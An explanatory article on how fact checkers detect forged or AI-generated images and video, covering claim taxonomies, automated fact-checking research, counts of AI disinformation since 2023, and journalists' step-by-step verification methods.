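# Detecting forged images and video in fact checking

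## Pictures and video as claims and as evidence

Fact checking usually means testing a claim already in circulation, made by a politician or in a viral post, against evidence and publishing a verdict. Journalists began doing this kind of fact checking in the early 2000s. The term also covers checking articles before publication, which magazines such as *TIME* began doing in the 1920s. Many viral claims come with a photograph or a video. Some of these are forgeries, edited by hand or made with AI, and others are genuine but have a false story attached.

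Such a post raises the questions of whether the picture is an unaltered capture of a real scene (authenticity) and whether the claim someone makes with it is true (veracity). The answers can differ, since a forged picture can accompany a true claim and a genuine picture can accompany a false one.

In a chapter of UNESCO's *Journalism, 'Fake News' & Disinformation* (2018), a handbook for teaching journalists, Alexios Mantzarlis separates fact checking from verification. Reporters verify material from the public before publication by looking for eyewitnesses, working out where a photo was taken, or running a reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture on the web. Verification ends with a decision to publish a story or stop it, while a fact check ends with a verdict on a claim. Debunking a viral hoax draws on both skills. A reporter who discovers that a photo is fake can drop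 it, but a fact checker still has to tell readers what is known about the claim.

### From claim to verdict

Mantzarlis describes three phases of a fact check. The checker finds claims that can and should be checked, looks for the best available evidence, and then evaluates each claim against that evidence, usually on a scale of truthfulness. Automated fact checking uses software to attempt the same work. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) organized the research on text into one framework of claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification production. *Multimodal Automated Fact-Checking* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2023) extended that framework to images, audio and video. "Multimodal" means involving more than one of these kinds of content.

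Their first stage is claim detection and extraction. Detection picks out statements that are both checkable and worth checking. Akhtar and colleagues added extraction because a picture or recording seldom states its claim in a usable form. The software has to read the words printed on a meme, or transcribe speech, and then work out from the context what the post asserts. Mistakes at this stage carry through to the later ones. In *M4FC*, a dataset built from the work of 22 fact-checking organisations, Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych (2025) asked models to turn screenshots of social media posts into checkable sentences. They read fifty outputs from Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, and found 38 accurate, nine partly correct and three wrong because the model had missed sarcasm. One of those three was the opposite of the post's real claim.

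The next step is retrieving evidence, which researchers have approached in two ways. Some systems use the item itself as evidence and search its pixels, sound or metadata (the technical record stored with the file) for signs of tampering. Others fetch outside material, such as news reports or earlier copies of the picture. Examining the item can expose an edit, but checking whether police have arrested a politician, for example, generally requires outside material.

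The last stage produces a verdict and a justification. A common set of verdicts, taken from the text benchmark FEVER, is that the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or is not enough to do either. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) applies these verdicts to multimodal claims. Akhtar and colleagues divided the verdict on multimodal content into three classification tasks. Manipulation classification determines whether someone altered or fabricated the content. Out-of-context classification determines whether a post pairs unchanged content with a misleading account of it. Veracity classification determines whether the evidence supports the claim. The justification can mark the misleading part of a picture, highlight the decisive evidence, or explain the reasoning in prose.

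Akhtar and colleagues include in manipulation classification correct claims to which someone has added manipulated content to make them more credible. Even within their scheme, then, showing that content was manipulated does not show that the claim is false. The three tasks also concern different things: the file, the match between the file and its caption, and the facts in the world. Checking one post may require all three tasks, yet most of the datasets in their survey address only one.

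*Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) still sorts earlier research by the three-way split. Geng and colleagues divide the work more finely, into six tasks: extracting the claim, predicting the claimant's intent, detecting fake images, recovering an image's original context, verifying its location and predicting the verdict.

### Three roles of a picture

Authenticity matters to a different degree depending on what the picture is doing in the fact check.

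Sometimes a picture only carries a written claim, usually as a meme with a sentence printed across it. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of a much-shared Vote Leave poster from the Brexit campaign. Once the software or the journalist has the sentence, they can check it like any other text, and it hardly matters whether the background photo is real. MediaReview, fact checkers' labelling scheme for images and recordings, allows for this. Under *New Media Types*, a draft of its rating categories, a checker can rate such a file "original" even if the words on it are false.

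In other cases someone offers the picture as proof. US forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, and a picture soon spread that appeared to show people in military fatigues leading him away from a plane. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found that it was made with AI. Authenticity matters here because the picture persuades people only if they believe a camera recorded the scene.

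A checker may also use a picture to test a claim. Full Fact compared the suspect image with real imagery of Maduro's arrival, in which he appears to wear blue clothing on the tarmac; the AI version shows him in a white shirt and dark jacket. Geng and colleagues built a task around maps and satellite views, which human checkers often use to confirm a location. In their example, the road network under the Sart Canal Bridge matches the photo, and a checker can rule out another candidate, the Ringvaart aqueduct, because it spans a four-lane highway. Checking a text-only claim can also require pictures, and *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* examines when such visual evidence is necessary. A checker who relies on a forged reference picture will get the wrong answer, so checkers also need to know whether their own evidence is authentic.

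The same picture can serve first as a claim and later as evidence. In January 2026 the US Homeland Security Secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had helped lead a protest at a Minnesota church. Levy Armstrong's expression in it is neutral. About half an hour later the White House posted the same picture, altered to show tears running down her face. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* shows the two versions side by side, so the photograph Noem posted as an announcement now serves as evidence of the edit. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the next day Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest.

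### Kinds of deception

The White House picture is a local edit, meaning that most of the photograph is real and one part is not. *MMMMM* (2026), a taxonomy of misinformation that combines text and images, distinguishes edits that add fake details, remove real ones, replace whole elements or change text within the image. MediaReview puts most of these under "transformed". Its *TransformedContent* page requires that adding or deleting visual elements change the image's meaning, with intent to mislead, so merely brightening a photo would not qualify. Misleading crops have their own category, *EditedOrCroppedContent*.

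It can be hard to tell afterwards whether an image is wholly synthetic, with no photograph underneath, or a local edit of an existing picture. Google embeds an invisible watermark in the output of several of its AI tools, and Full Fact relied partly on that watermark in the Maduro case. Google has acknowledged, however, that the watermark cannot show whether AI made the whole picture or changed an existing one. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of claims that professional fact checkers have examined, uses the single tag "AI-generated" for both.

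An image or video can mislead without being edited if it is shared out of context. After Maduro's capture, people shared a video of Venezuelans tearing down his posters, with captions that placed the scene after his arrest. Full Fact's *Viral video of protesters tearing down Maduro billboard is from 2024* traced the footage to July 2024, after a disputed presidential election. MediaReview labels this "missing context", and its definition, *DecontextualizedContent*, mentions wrong dates, wrong locations and short clips from longer videos. A forgery detector estimates from the file whether someone edited or generated it, so it could correctly find no forgery in the billboard video and still not reveal that the captions were false.

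Definitions of authenticity based on cameras and scenes don't fit fake documents and screenshots well. A picture of a tweet has to be checked by whether the named account ever posted it. *New Media Types* classifies a screenshot of a fake tweet as "staged", the same category it uses for scenes performed by actors. Forgers can now generate entire screenshots and documents with AI. *TextFake* (2026) collects 20,000 images of screenshots and paper documents, half of them AI-generated, to test whether detectors that do well on natural scenes also work on images full of text.

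MediaReview classes video or audio as "edited" if someone has cut, rearranged or spliced it, and as "transformed" if someone has changed its speed, dubbed its sound or altered what is visible. Deepfakes, which use AI to make a person appear to do or say something they did not, count as transformed. Cruder methods, which researchers call cheap fakes, can do as much harm. In 2019 an altered video that made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, look drunk went viral. According to the Reporters' Lab (2022), a research group at Duke University, 32 hours passed before one of Facebook's fact-checking partners rated it false.

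*MediaManipulationRatingEnumeration*, the page that lists these categories, states that most are not mutually exclusive and that each applies to an item as someone shared it in a particular context. A parody can be labelled as parody on the site that made it and as "missing context" on an account that reposts it without making clear that it is a joke. *MMMMM* also records the reverse deception, in which a post falsely claims that a real, unaltered image is fake.

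### Authenticity against veracity

The *New Media Types* draft replaced an earlier MediaReview rating, "authentic", with "original", presumably because "authentic" sounds like an endorsement of the whole post. Under the published definition of *OriginalMediaContent*, an item need only show no evidence of misleading alteration, and it "may still contain false or misleading claims". In practice, both authentic and inauthentic media appear with true claims and with false ones.

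| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Authentic picture** | Noem's photograph of Levy Armstrong. Claim: officers arrested her. | Video of Venezuelans tearing down Maduro posters in July 2024. Claim: they did this after his capture in January 2026. |
| **Forged picture** | AI image of Maduro leaving a plane under guard. Claim: US forces captured him. | Fake photographs of Donald Trump's arrest, an example from Akhtar and colleagues. Claim: police arrested him in March 2023. |

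Each cell has to state a claim, because a picture alone does not determine its column. The White House picture belongs at the lower left with the claim "officers arrested Levy Armstrong" and at the lower right with the claim "she sobbed as they led her away". In *Fact or Fake?*, Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) treat the image and its text together as the thing to check. They point out that deepfake detectors address whether someone manipulated the image, not whether the accompanying claim is true.

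The lower left cell causes the most confusion, and the wording of fact checks adds to it. Dirga (2026), in *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos*, stated the claim as "Images and videos show Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro's arrest" and rated it false, but reported the arrest itself as a fact. The two are consistent because "this photo shows X" means that X happened, that a camera recorded it, and that this file is the recording, without material changes. Proof of forgery refutes the second or third part but does not bear on whether X happened.

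If a photo shows an event, the event happened, so a photo cannot show something that never happened. Concluding that an event never happened because a photo of it is fake is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. It is just as invalid to conclude that a picture is real because the event happened, and this mistake probably helps fakes spread after real news. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* noted that the US administration had confirmed the capture before it released any official image of him in custody, so the claim that he was captured never depended on the pictures. Where a forged picture was the only support for a claim, exposing it leaves the claim without evidence but does not refute it. For the sobbing claim, there is also evidence against it, since the unedited photograph contradicts what the edited one appears to show.

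Software can trip over the same wording. Anyone who builds a dataset by attaching Dirga's "false" to the sentence "Maduro was arrested" has taught the system an error. Rothermel and colleagues complain that almost all existing benchmarks fold authenticity and veracity into one label, and they score four properties separately: the authenticity of the media, whether the post puts the media in the right context, the veracity of the claim, and whether the post leaves out crucial context. Each score runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for complete uncertainty. An overall score, which they call integrity, is the lowest of the last three:

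integrity = min(contextualisation, veracity, context coverage)

A post that scores +1 for contextualisation and +1 for veracity but −0.8 for context coverage gets an integrity score of −0.8, well below the benchmark's −1/3 threshold for a compromised claim. The formula does not include authenticity, so a forged picture lowers integrity only through one of the other scores, for instance if the post presents the picture as a record of the event.

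*EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the separation further. Its system receives an image with no caption and judges whether the situation shown has factual support, regardless of how the image was made. The test material includes AI-generated pictures of documented events, and the correct label for those is "supported". Full Fact's rating of the Maduro picture, "altered", is about the image itself. But a generated picture of a real event also contains details that its maker or the model had to invent, and each of those is a small claim. The AI picture surrounds Maduro with four people in military fatigues, while in the real images of him getting off the plane, at night, the people around him are wearing black jackets.

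## How often fact checks depend on images and video, and how often these are forged

People attach pictures to claims partly because pictures make claims easier to believe, even when they prove nothing. Akhtar and colleagues refer to a "photo truthiness" effect and cite experiments that the psychologist Eryn Newman and colleagues published in 2012. Participants saw the names of celebrities and quickly judged a statement about each one. Some participants judged whether it was true that the person was alive, and others whether it was true that the person was dead. Some of the names came with a photograph of the celebrity at work, which is no evidence either way. When participants did not know the name, a photograph made them more likely to answer "true" to either statement. In another experiment, photographs raised belief in general-knowledge statements, such as one that giraffes are the only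 mammals unable to jump. Verbal information about the celebrities had a similar effect, so the effect may not depend on any special trust in photographs.

A post can therefore gain credibility from a genuine picture that has no bearing on its claim. Pictures probably add the most credibility when readers know little about the subject, since the celebrity photographs made claims more believable when the names were unfamiliar.

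Pictures also seem to help posts spread. Yiyi Li and Ying Xie (2020), cited by Akhtar and colleagues, found that a picture raised engagement with Twitter posts about airlines and sport utility vehicles, even after correcting for the possibility that people add pictures to posts that would have done well anyway. The effect may differ for political rumours. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the media in fact-checked claims, cites research showing that images associated with misinformation get more engagement than other images. That comparison can't separate the effect of the picture from the effect of the story, which may attract attention because it is surprising.

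Dufour and colleagues list several explanations from other researchers for why images are persuasive: people process images differently from text, they may treat a picture as an objective trace of reality, and a picture can highlight particular points in a message. AI images can also draw large audiences. One was among the 20 most widely viewed posts in Facebook's report for the third quarter of 2023. DiResta and Goldstein looked at more than a hundred Facebook pages that post AI images and found comments indicating that many users did not know where the images came from.

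### The AMMeBa survey, 2021 to 2023

The largest count of pictures in fact checks is AMMeBa, by a team from Google, the Reporters' Lab and the fact-checking organisations Full Fact, Factly and Maldita.es. Over two years, 83 raters labelled 135,838 fact checks in English. All carried ClaimReview markup, machine-readable labels that identify the claim and the verdict. They came from 166 websites, but the ten largest contributors, led by Snopes and PolitiFact, supplied about 58%. A few date from the 1990s and most from after 2016, when ClaimReview began. The data end on 18 November 2023, before most of today's image and video generators existed, so the survey is now mainly useful as history.

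The raters first decided whether each claim was "media-based". A claim counted if, without the post's picture or recording, it would make no sense, lose much of its effect, lose evidence for its truth or disappear altogether. It did not count if the picture was unrelated or only decorative. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that this judgement is partly subjective, and they settled it through several rounds of trial labelling.

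By this test, about 80% of the claims in the most recent part of the data relied on media. Images were the most common kind for most of the period, but from 2022 video was more common, eventually appearing in more than 60% of media-based claims. So by late 2023, roughly half of all the claims fact checkers examined probably involved video.

The raters described images in much more detail than video, so the survey's findings about methods of deception apply mainly to still pictures. The most common method was false context, often with an unmodified picture. Simple methods like this still made up the majority when data collection stopped. An earlier study of COVID-19 misinformation, which Dufour and colleagues cite, also found many more misleading contexts than altered pictures. Many of these cases, like the video of the Maduro billboard, contain no forgery for a detector to find.

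AI-generated content was rare in the survey until the spring of 2023, then increased sharply. The press had been warning about it since the late 2010s. The fake photographs of Donald Trump's arrest date from March 2023.

The survey also sorted images by composition. "Basic" images look like a photograph of a single scene, while "complex" ones include screenshots, charts, collages and pictures with added text. Dufour and colleagues made this distinction because the type of content affects how well forensic tools and reverse image search work. Text was very common in the images, and it was often the claim itself.

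### Why another count found 28.68%

Akhtar and colleagues also labelled fact checks by hand but found a much lower share. Of 9,255 claims, 28.68% either contained images, video or audio or required reasoning about them. Images accounted for 20.07% of all claims, video for 8.06% and audio for 0.55%.

Both teams took their articles from fact checkers who use ClaimReview, so the gap does not come from comparing fact checks with other kinds of material. Different definitions probably explain part of it. Suppose a post says that the government will close every public library, above a photograph of a boarded-up building. Dufour and colleagues could count it, because the claim would be less effective without the photograph. Someone labelling the same fact check for Akhtar and colleagues could treat it as a text claim, since the checker only needs to find out what the government has decided. But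 Akhtar and colleagues' definition is broader in another respect, because it includes written claims that a checker can test only by looking at pictures.

The samples also differ. The 80% figure covers only the latest part of a long series, while 28.68% is an average over a whole collection. Akhtar and colleagues found two and a half times as many claims with images as with video, but in AMMeBa video was more common than images from 2022. The Akhtar collection may therefore contain more older claims, or more from outlets that mostly check what politicians say. Neither team measured how much of the gap each difference explains.

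The lower figure is closer to the share of claims that a text-only automated system could not handle. The higher figure better indicates how often a picture helps a false claim persuade people. Neither figure estimates how many pictures are forged.

### AI content since 2023

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network that includes fact checkers across the EU and Norway, has counted AI-made disinformation every month since March 2023. The first count found 47 cases in 1,006 fact-checking articles, or 5%, according to *EDMO Starts Monitoring Disinformation Generated by AI*, a notice from EDMO's Central European hub, CEDMO.

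The share was 12% in October 2025, according to EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025). It reached another record in November (EDMO, 2025) and was higher still in December (*AI-generated disinformation is on the rise*, 2026). It peaked at 20% in January and March 2026, according to *Notícias falsas criadas ou manipuladas com IA continuam a aumentar* (2026), an article in the Portuguese newspaper Jornal Económico. The share then fell in April and May and rose again over the next two months, as the Portuguese broadcaster RTP reported in *IA volta a ser muito utilizada para desinformar* (2026).

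EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) gives the June figures, and Jornal Económico's *Desinformação criada com recurso à IA volta a aumentar* (2026) gives the July figures. The share fell again in August, then rose to 15% in September, according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026).

| Month | Fact-checking articles | Articles on AI content | Share |
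|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1,006 | 47 | 5% |
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| November 2025 | 1,486 | 205 | 14% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |
| July 2026 | 1,397 | 253 | 18% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

AI content takes up much more of fact checkers' work than it did in early 2023, but the trend since late 2025 is less clear. The organisations recorded 210 AI cases in both October 2025 and June 2026, and the share was higher in June only because they published 361 fewer articles than in October. The number of organisations also changed, from 23 in the first count to 38 in December 2025 and 30 in July 2026.

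Single events can also move the figures. EDMO attributed the June increase to a trend for AI-made videos of football fans, often sexualised, during the men's World Cup. The AI share dropped in August, when a migration crisis in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, dominated the news. About 22% of that month's articles were about immigration, compared with 14% in September. If most of the Ceuta posts used old footage or plain text, they would have lowered the AI share without any fall in the number of AI fakes.

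The September cases varied widely. EDMO describes AI images and videos of Ukrainians being forced into the army, a fabricated crowd of Indians arriving at Zagreb Airport, and a picture of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, wearing a Palestinian flag at the UN. Other cases were fake videos of floods in Nepal and Tibet, which people probably shared to earn money.

Full Fact also recorded an increase, suspecting the use of AI in four of its fact checks in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. In *What's the harm?*, published on 5 October 2026, it reported that AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything it fact checks. That is well above EDMO's 15% for September, but Full Fact is a single organisation that chooses what to cover and works mainly on claims circulating in Britain.

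EDMO's figures are shares of all fact checks, including those with no picture, so the AI share among fact checks that involve media must be higher. If 80% of fact checks still involved media, as AMMeBa found, and all the AI cases were among them, EDMO's 15% would be about 19% of media-based fact checks. The true rate of forgery would be higher still, because EDMO's AI figures leave out pictures altered by hand. The figures also don't show whether false context is still more common than altered content, as it was in 2023. Even at the 20% peak, four out of five fact checks were about something other than AI-made content.

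### How much of it does harm

*AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, by Full Fact and the University of Westminster, examines the possible consequences of AI-made falsehoods. It uses 112 examples that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026, which people in Britain saw tens of millions of times in total. The examples include audio and false statements by chatbots as well as videos and altered images, so the results are not only about images and video.

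They used a model from an earlier four-year research project to assess whether a false claim could contribute to specific consequences in eight fields, including violent unrest, financial loss through scams, damage to health, and changes in political attitudes. They judged that 46 of the 112 examples (41.1%) had substantive potential to cause or contribute to at least one of these consequences, or had already done so. The other 66 (58.9%) had very limited potential or none.

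Many more examples misled people than posed a risk of harm. The researchers found that 94 of the examples gave a substantively false or misleading impression, while 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. At least 48 examples therefore misled people in substance but were unlikely to have the consequences in the model. Most of the potential outcomes the researchers identified (39) could affect much or all of society, for example through unrest or shifts in political attitudes. Ten could affect a particular group, such as Jews, Muslims, trans people or the police.

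The percentages depend on which examples the researchers chose, and Full Fact describes the collection as a snapshot. They are also mostly judgements about what could happen. Someone who loses money to a scam can trace the loss to a particular fake, but it is much harder to tell how much one video changed people's views on immigration. To account for this, the model includes harm that builds up when people see similar claims repeatedly.

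*Seeing is believing* (2025), a blog post from the London School of Economics, argues that visual misinformation is dangerous because of the political narratives it draws on, and that fact checking individual items therefore cannot solve the problem. EDMO's cases from June 2026 include one that fits this argument, an AI image of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, copying a pose of Hitler's. A checker can prove that he never posed that way, but people who already compare him to Hitler may not care. The argument applies less well to an image that works only if people believe it shows something that happened, such as a fake photograph of a street supposedly wrecked by migrants.

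### Limits of the counts

All of these figures describe the work of fact checkers, who choose claims that they can check and that seem important enough. A harmless AI picture of a kitten may reach millions of people without anyone checking it, and a false rumour in a private chat may never come to a checker's attention. So when EDMO reports that 15% of fact-checking articles involved AI, that does not mean 15% of false posts did, and the share among all pictures online could be very different. These percentages are therefore unsuitable as the prior probability that a random picture from the web is fake.

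Changes in what fact checkers choose to cover can look like changes in what is circulating. An organisation that hires a specialist in AI video will probably publish more articles about AI video, even if the number of fakes stays the same.

Checkers can also miss the use of AI, especially as generators improve. If they recognised four out of five AI cases among the claims they examined, the 235 that EDMO recorded in September would imply a true total of about 294, or 19% of the articles. If they had recognised only three out of five a year earlier, the recorded share would have risen by a third over the year even if the true share had not changed. Wrongly labelling genuine pictures as AI would inflate the count. Full Fact's early figures were for fact checks where it *suspected* AI, so both kinds of error could affect them.

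EDMO told the EESC, an EU advisory body, that it gathers its data through a monthly questionnaire sent to the fact-checking organisations in its network, which then numbered 55 across the EU and Norway. For October 2025, 32 organisations contributed. The total is a count of articles, so one fake that spreads across several countries can be counted several times. The June report, for instance, links to separate articles from Spain and from EDMO's Belgium and Luxembourg hub about AI images of women at World Cup matches. The total may be a fair measure of how much work AI fakes create for fact checkers, but the number of distinct fakes is smaller.

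AMMeBa covers only articles in English and depends on ClaimReview markup, which 60% of fact checkers surveyed in 2023 used. To find out how common forged or misleading pictures are on a platform, researchers have to sample the platform itself. Dufour and colleagues describe a study in which Yang and colleagues hand-labelled a random sample of political images from Facebook and found that a large share contained elements of misinformation. This kind of sampling doesn't depend on what fact checkers choose to check, but the labellers still have to recognise the forgeries.

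## How journalists verify a photo or video

Journalists usually check where a picture came from before they look for signs of forgery in the file. They try to find out who made it, where and when, and compare this with what the post says. This also exposes genuine pictures with false captions. Poynter (2026), a US journalism institute, described how newsrooms now handle bystander video, and its advice fits the order below.

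| Step | What the checker starts with | What the checker hopes to get |
|---|---|---|
| Save the file | The post | A copy that survives deletion, in the best available quality |
| Find the earliest copy | The caption, credits and reposts | The first upload and its date |
| Contact the uploader | The account that posted first | The camera file and an account of how they filmed it |
| Run a reverse image search | The picture, or still frames from a video | Older or different versions |
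| Establish the place | Landmarks, signs, terrain | A location on a map |
| Establish the time | Shadows, weather, known events | A date and time, or a range |
| Compare other footage | Other recordings of the event | Agreement or contradiction |
| Run forensic tools | The best copy of the file | A score, a watermark or a map of suspicious areas |

Checkers do not always follow this order. For example, a reverse image search takes seconds, so it often makes sense to run one first.

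### Saving the file and tracing its source

Journalists first save a copy of the photo or video in case the post is taken down. The Minnesota Star Tribune analysed videos of federal officers killing Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, and its video journalist Amanda Anderson stressed the need to save copies. Poynter advises journalists to download the file rather than screen-record it, which lowers the quality and loses the metadata. A web archive such as the Wayback Machine also preserves the wording of the post, which is the claim the checker must assess.

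The saved copy may already be damaged, because platforms compress uploads and strip metadata. In *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can't Trust Our Eyes*, a set of interviews in the Columbia Journalism Review, Malachy Browne of the New York Times warned that a changed frame rate can make investigators miss a missile's detonation. A camera recording at 30 frames a second captures one frame every 33 milliseconds. If a platform keeps only half of the frames, a flash that appeared in just one has a 50% chance of being lost.

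Checkers look for the earliest copy by following credits and reposts backwards and searching each platform by keyword and date. Loreben Tuquero of the fact-checking site PolitiFact told Poynter that advanced search can also show whether the first account to post has a history of dubious content. But the earliest copy a checker can find may not be the earliest that exists. Robert Trafford of Forensic Architecture, a research agency, told CJR that most of the material his colleagues use from Gaza arrives through Telegram and other group-based channels. His colleagues get into some of those groups only because members already trust them, and a public search would miss what people post there.

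The checker then asks the uploader for the original file, and asks where they were standing and what else they recorded. Someone who was present can often supply a longer clip or photos taken just before and after, which a forger would also have to fake. But many uploaders are anonymous, and in *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026) ask how a reporter can be confident that the person on a video call is who they claim to be.

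Identifying an uploader can also endanger that person. In November 2026, Ukrainian strikes destroyed part of the Kerch Bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea, and a passenger filmed the gap from a train. According to Meduza's *See the damage to the Crimean Bridge after Ukraine’s strikes* (2026), the Telegram channel Exilenova+ published the footage. Russian authorities were soon searching for the passenger, a Ukrainian official said in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia looking for passenger who filmed Crimean Bridge damage* (2026). A journalist verifying the video would have had good reason not to publish the passenger's name.

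### Why an original settles the question

A reverse image search can turn up the same picture from before the event it supposedly shows, which proves the caption false. It can also turn up a different version of the picture. Henk van Ess, a Dutch trainer in online investigation, gives an example in his *AI Detection Reporting Guide* for the Global Investigative Journalism Network. Someone altered a 2004 photograph of a US soldier by adding a patch reading "DOING THE WORK OF", along with Russian, German and French flags. Van Ess's software marks the area that someone may have altered and estimates how likely an alteration is. With the 2004 photograph next to the altered one, anyone can see what changed and what was there before.

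Comparing a suspect image with earlier copies works because two separate photographs never match in every detail. Clouds move, people shift their weight and fabric folds differently. If two files match everywhere except on one patch of a uniform, one must have been made from the other, or both from a third. Publication dates usually show which came first. A detector score only estimates how much a file resembles known forgeries, and it doesn't show what the camera recorded.

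Publication dates can mislead if a forger posts an altered picture before the photographer publishes the real one. The checker then needs the camera file or shots taken just before or after the picture. Schellmann and Kshirsagar point out that people can now fabricate the websites, documents and records that reporters once checked against. A copy that a picture agency or web archive stored before the dispute began is therefore much better evidence than a supposed original that appears afterwards.

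A wholly synthetic image has no original photograph, so a reverse image search finds only other copies of the fake or nothing. The search would also find nothing for a genuine photograph taken ten minutes ago, so an empty result is not evidence of AI. The checker has to look for contradictions with the real place or event, a watermark, or an admission by the maker. Pablo Xavier, for example, told BuzzFeed News that he made the 2023 picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket because he thought it was funny.

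Some generated pictures have a source that a checker can find, because people can give an AI tool a real photograph to start from. Van Ess describes an AI video that supposedly showed an Israeli missile hitting Evin Prison in Iran. Its maker had generated it from a 2023 photograph, and the shrubs were leafless although the strike supposedly happened in summer.

### Establishing place and time

Journalists geolocate a photo or video, meaning they work out where it was taken, by matching buildings, road markings and hills against maps, street-level photographs and satellite images. Bellingcat, an investigative group, offers a search tool for people who have only a few clues, such as a church near a bridge near a gas station. AI models can also suggest locations. Google's AI Mode did best of the 24 that Bellingcat tested, but the researchers cautioned that a person still has to verify the answer.

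Geolocation fails when the frame contains nothing distinctive, such as a bare room or open water. Even a correct match only shows that the picture depicts a real place. The Evin video would have passed much of this test, because it began as a photograph of the actual prison. The reference images can also be unreliable. Krishna Karra of Bloomberg News told CJR that many of the satellite images the Chinese company MizarVision published during the Iran conflict were apparently other companies' pictures, sharpened with AI or recoloured. In July 2026 Google added an image generator to Google Earth that people could use to make fake satellite pictures, then withdrew it after an outcry.

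Once the place is known, shadows can help with the time. The height of an object divided by the length of its shadow on level ground gives the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon:

tan(sun's elevation) = height ÷ shadow length

Journalists can use shadows to check when a photo or video was taken. If a two-metre post casts a two-metre shadow, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. The sun usually reaches a given height once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the shadow's compass direction shows which it was. SunCalc, a free website, shows the sun's position for any place, date and time, so a checker can compare it with the picture. Shadows alone can't distinguish 21 April from 21 August, because the sun follows almost the same path on pairs of dates on either side of the summer solstice.

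The checker may be able to choose between the two using weather records, plants or a dated event. At night or under heavy cloud there are no sun shadows to measure, so the checker must rely on these other clues. If the evidence rules out the claimed time, the picture or its caption is wrong, but a matching time does not prove that the picture is real.

### Comparing footage before using software

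Comparing a clip with other recordings of the same event is a stronger test. At the Star Tribune, Anderson placed the clips of the shootings on one timeline by lining up the spikes that each gunshot made in the sound. This method has to allow for each camera's distance from the gun. Sound takes about 0.3 seconds to travel 100 metres, so a camera 100 metres farther away records the sound of the shot about nine frames later at 30 frames a second.

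The reporters could follow Jonathan Ross, the officer who shot Good, through several videos by his haircut. But they lost sight of him for a few frames between clips, so they decided not to report that he had left the scene.

Browne described a similar method in the Reuters Institute's *New York Times’ Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*. Videos of a strike in Iran appeared within about half an hour of each other. By placing them on a map, he confirmed that the first wave of attacks had hit both a school and the military facility beside it. Satellite images then showed that the strikes were very precise, which narrowed down who could have carried them out.

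Journalists can't compare recordings of an event when only one exists, or when several apparent sources are copies of the same clip. Genuine footage may also leave the main question unanswered. After the explosion at the Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza on 17 October 2023, major newsrooms studied the same videos and reached contradictory conclusions about who was responsible.

Journalists use forensic software last, partly because its results are hard to interpret without the earlier steps. Schellmann and Kshirsagar describe a case from July 2026 in which detection tools caught a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support because it contained an invisible watermark. When his office released an authentic photograph a few days later, some tools found no trace of AI and others reported a low probability, but none could prove that the picture was genuine. Reporters at a workshop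 in June also told Schellmann and Kshirsagar that a 70% confidence score was not much help. It is hard for an editor to defend a decision about whether to publish with a number that nobody in the newsroom can explain.

### The plugin and the checklist

Journalists can do many of these steps with InVID-WeVerify, a free browser extension that the news agency AFP helps to develop. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, lists it among newsroom tools for recognising synthetic media. Its developers now call it the Verification Plugin, and it has more than 140,000 users, according to *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026).

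A user gives the plugin's assistant a link or a file. The software extracts the text, images and videos and suggests tools for each. The image tools include a magnifier, a metadata reader, a location estimator, forensic filters and a detector of synthetic pictures. The video tools include one that extracts keyframes, which are representative stills that a checker can put into a reverse image search. The assistant also compares images with a database of fakes already debunked by fact checkers. It warns the user if a linked site is on a list of unreliable sources or has appeared in an earlier debunk. Both checks save time on recycled hoaxes but help little with a new fake from a new account.

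Van Ess's guide is a checklist for people that sorts warning signs into seven categories: implausibly perfect people and objects, broken geometry, traces in the pixels, artificial speech, details that do not fit the time or place, unnatural behaviour, and a general sense that something is wrong. Each category has a 30-second check for breaking news, a five-minute check for ordinary stories and a deeper check for stories where a mistake would have serious consequences. For details of time and place, a journalist can check whether the season looks right in 30 seconds, look up the weather on the claimed date in five minutes, or consult botanists and meteorologists for the deeper check.

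Checks on time and place will probably stay useful longest because they depend on facts outside the picture. Signs of poor rendering go out of date quickly. Van Ess once watched an experienced fact checker declare an AI image authentic because the hand had five fingers, and he now warns that using an outdated test can be worse than admitting uncertainty.

Some of the geometry tests also need correcting. Only parallel lines share a vanishing point, so a real photograph of a building's corner has a different one for each wall. Van Ess is therefore wrong to tell readers to treat more than one vanishing point on a building as an AI error. Perspective makes parallel shadows fan out or converge in a photograph, so his rule that shadows in sunlight should all point the same way is also wrong. A safer test is to draw a line from the tip of each shadow through the top of the object that casts it.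 With a single light source, those lines should all meet at one point.

### How journalists use these tools

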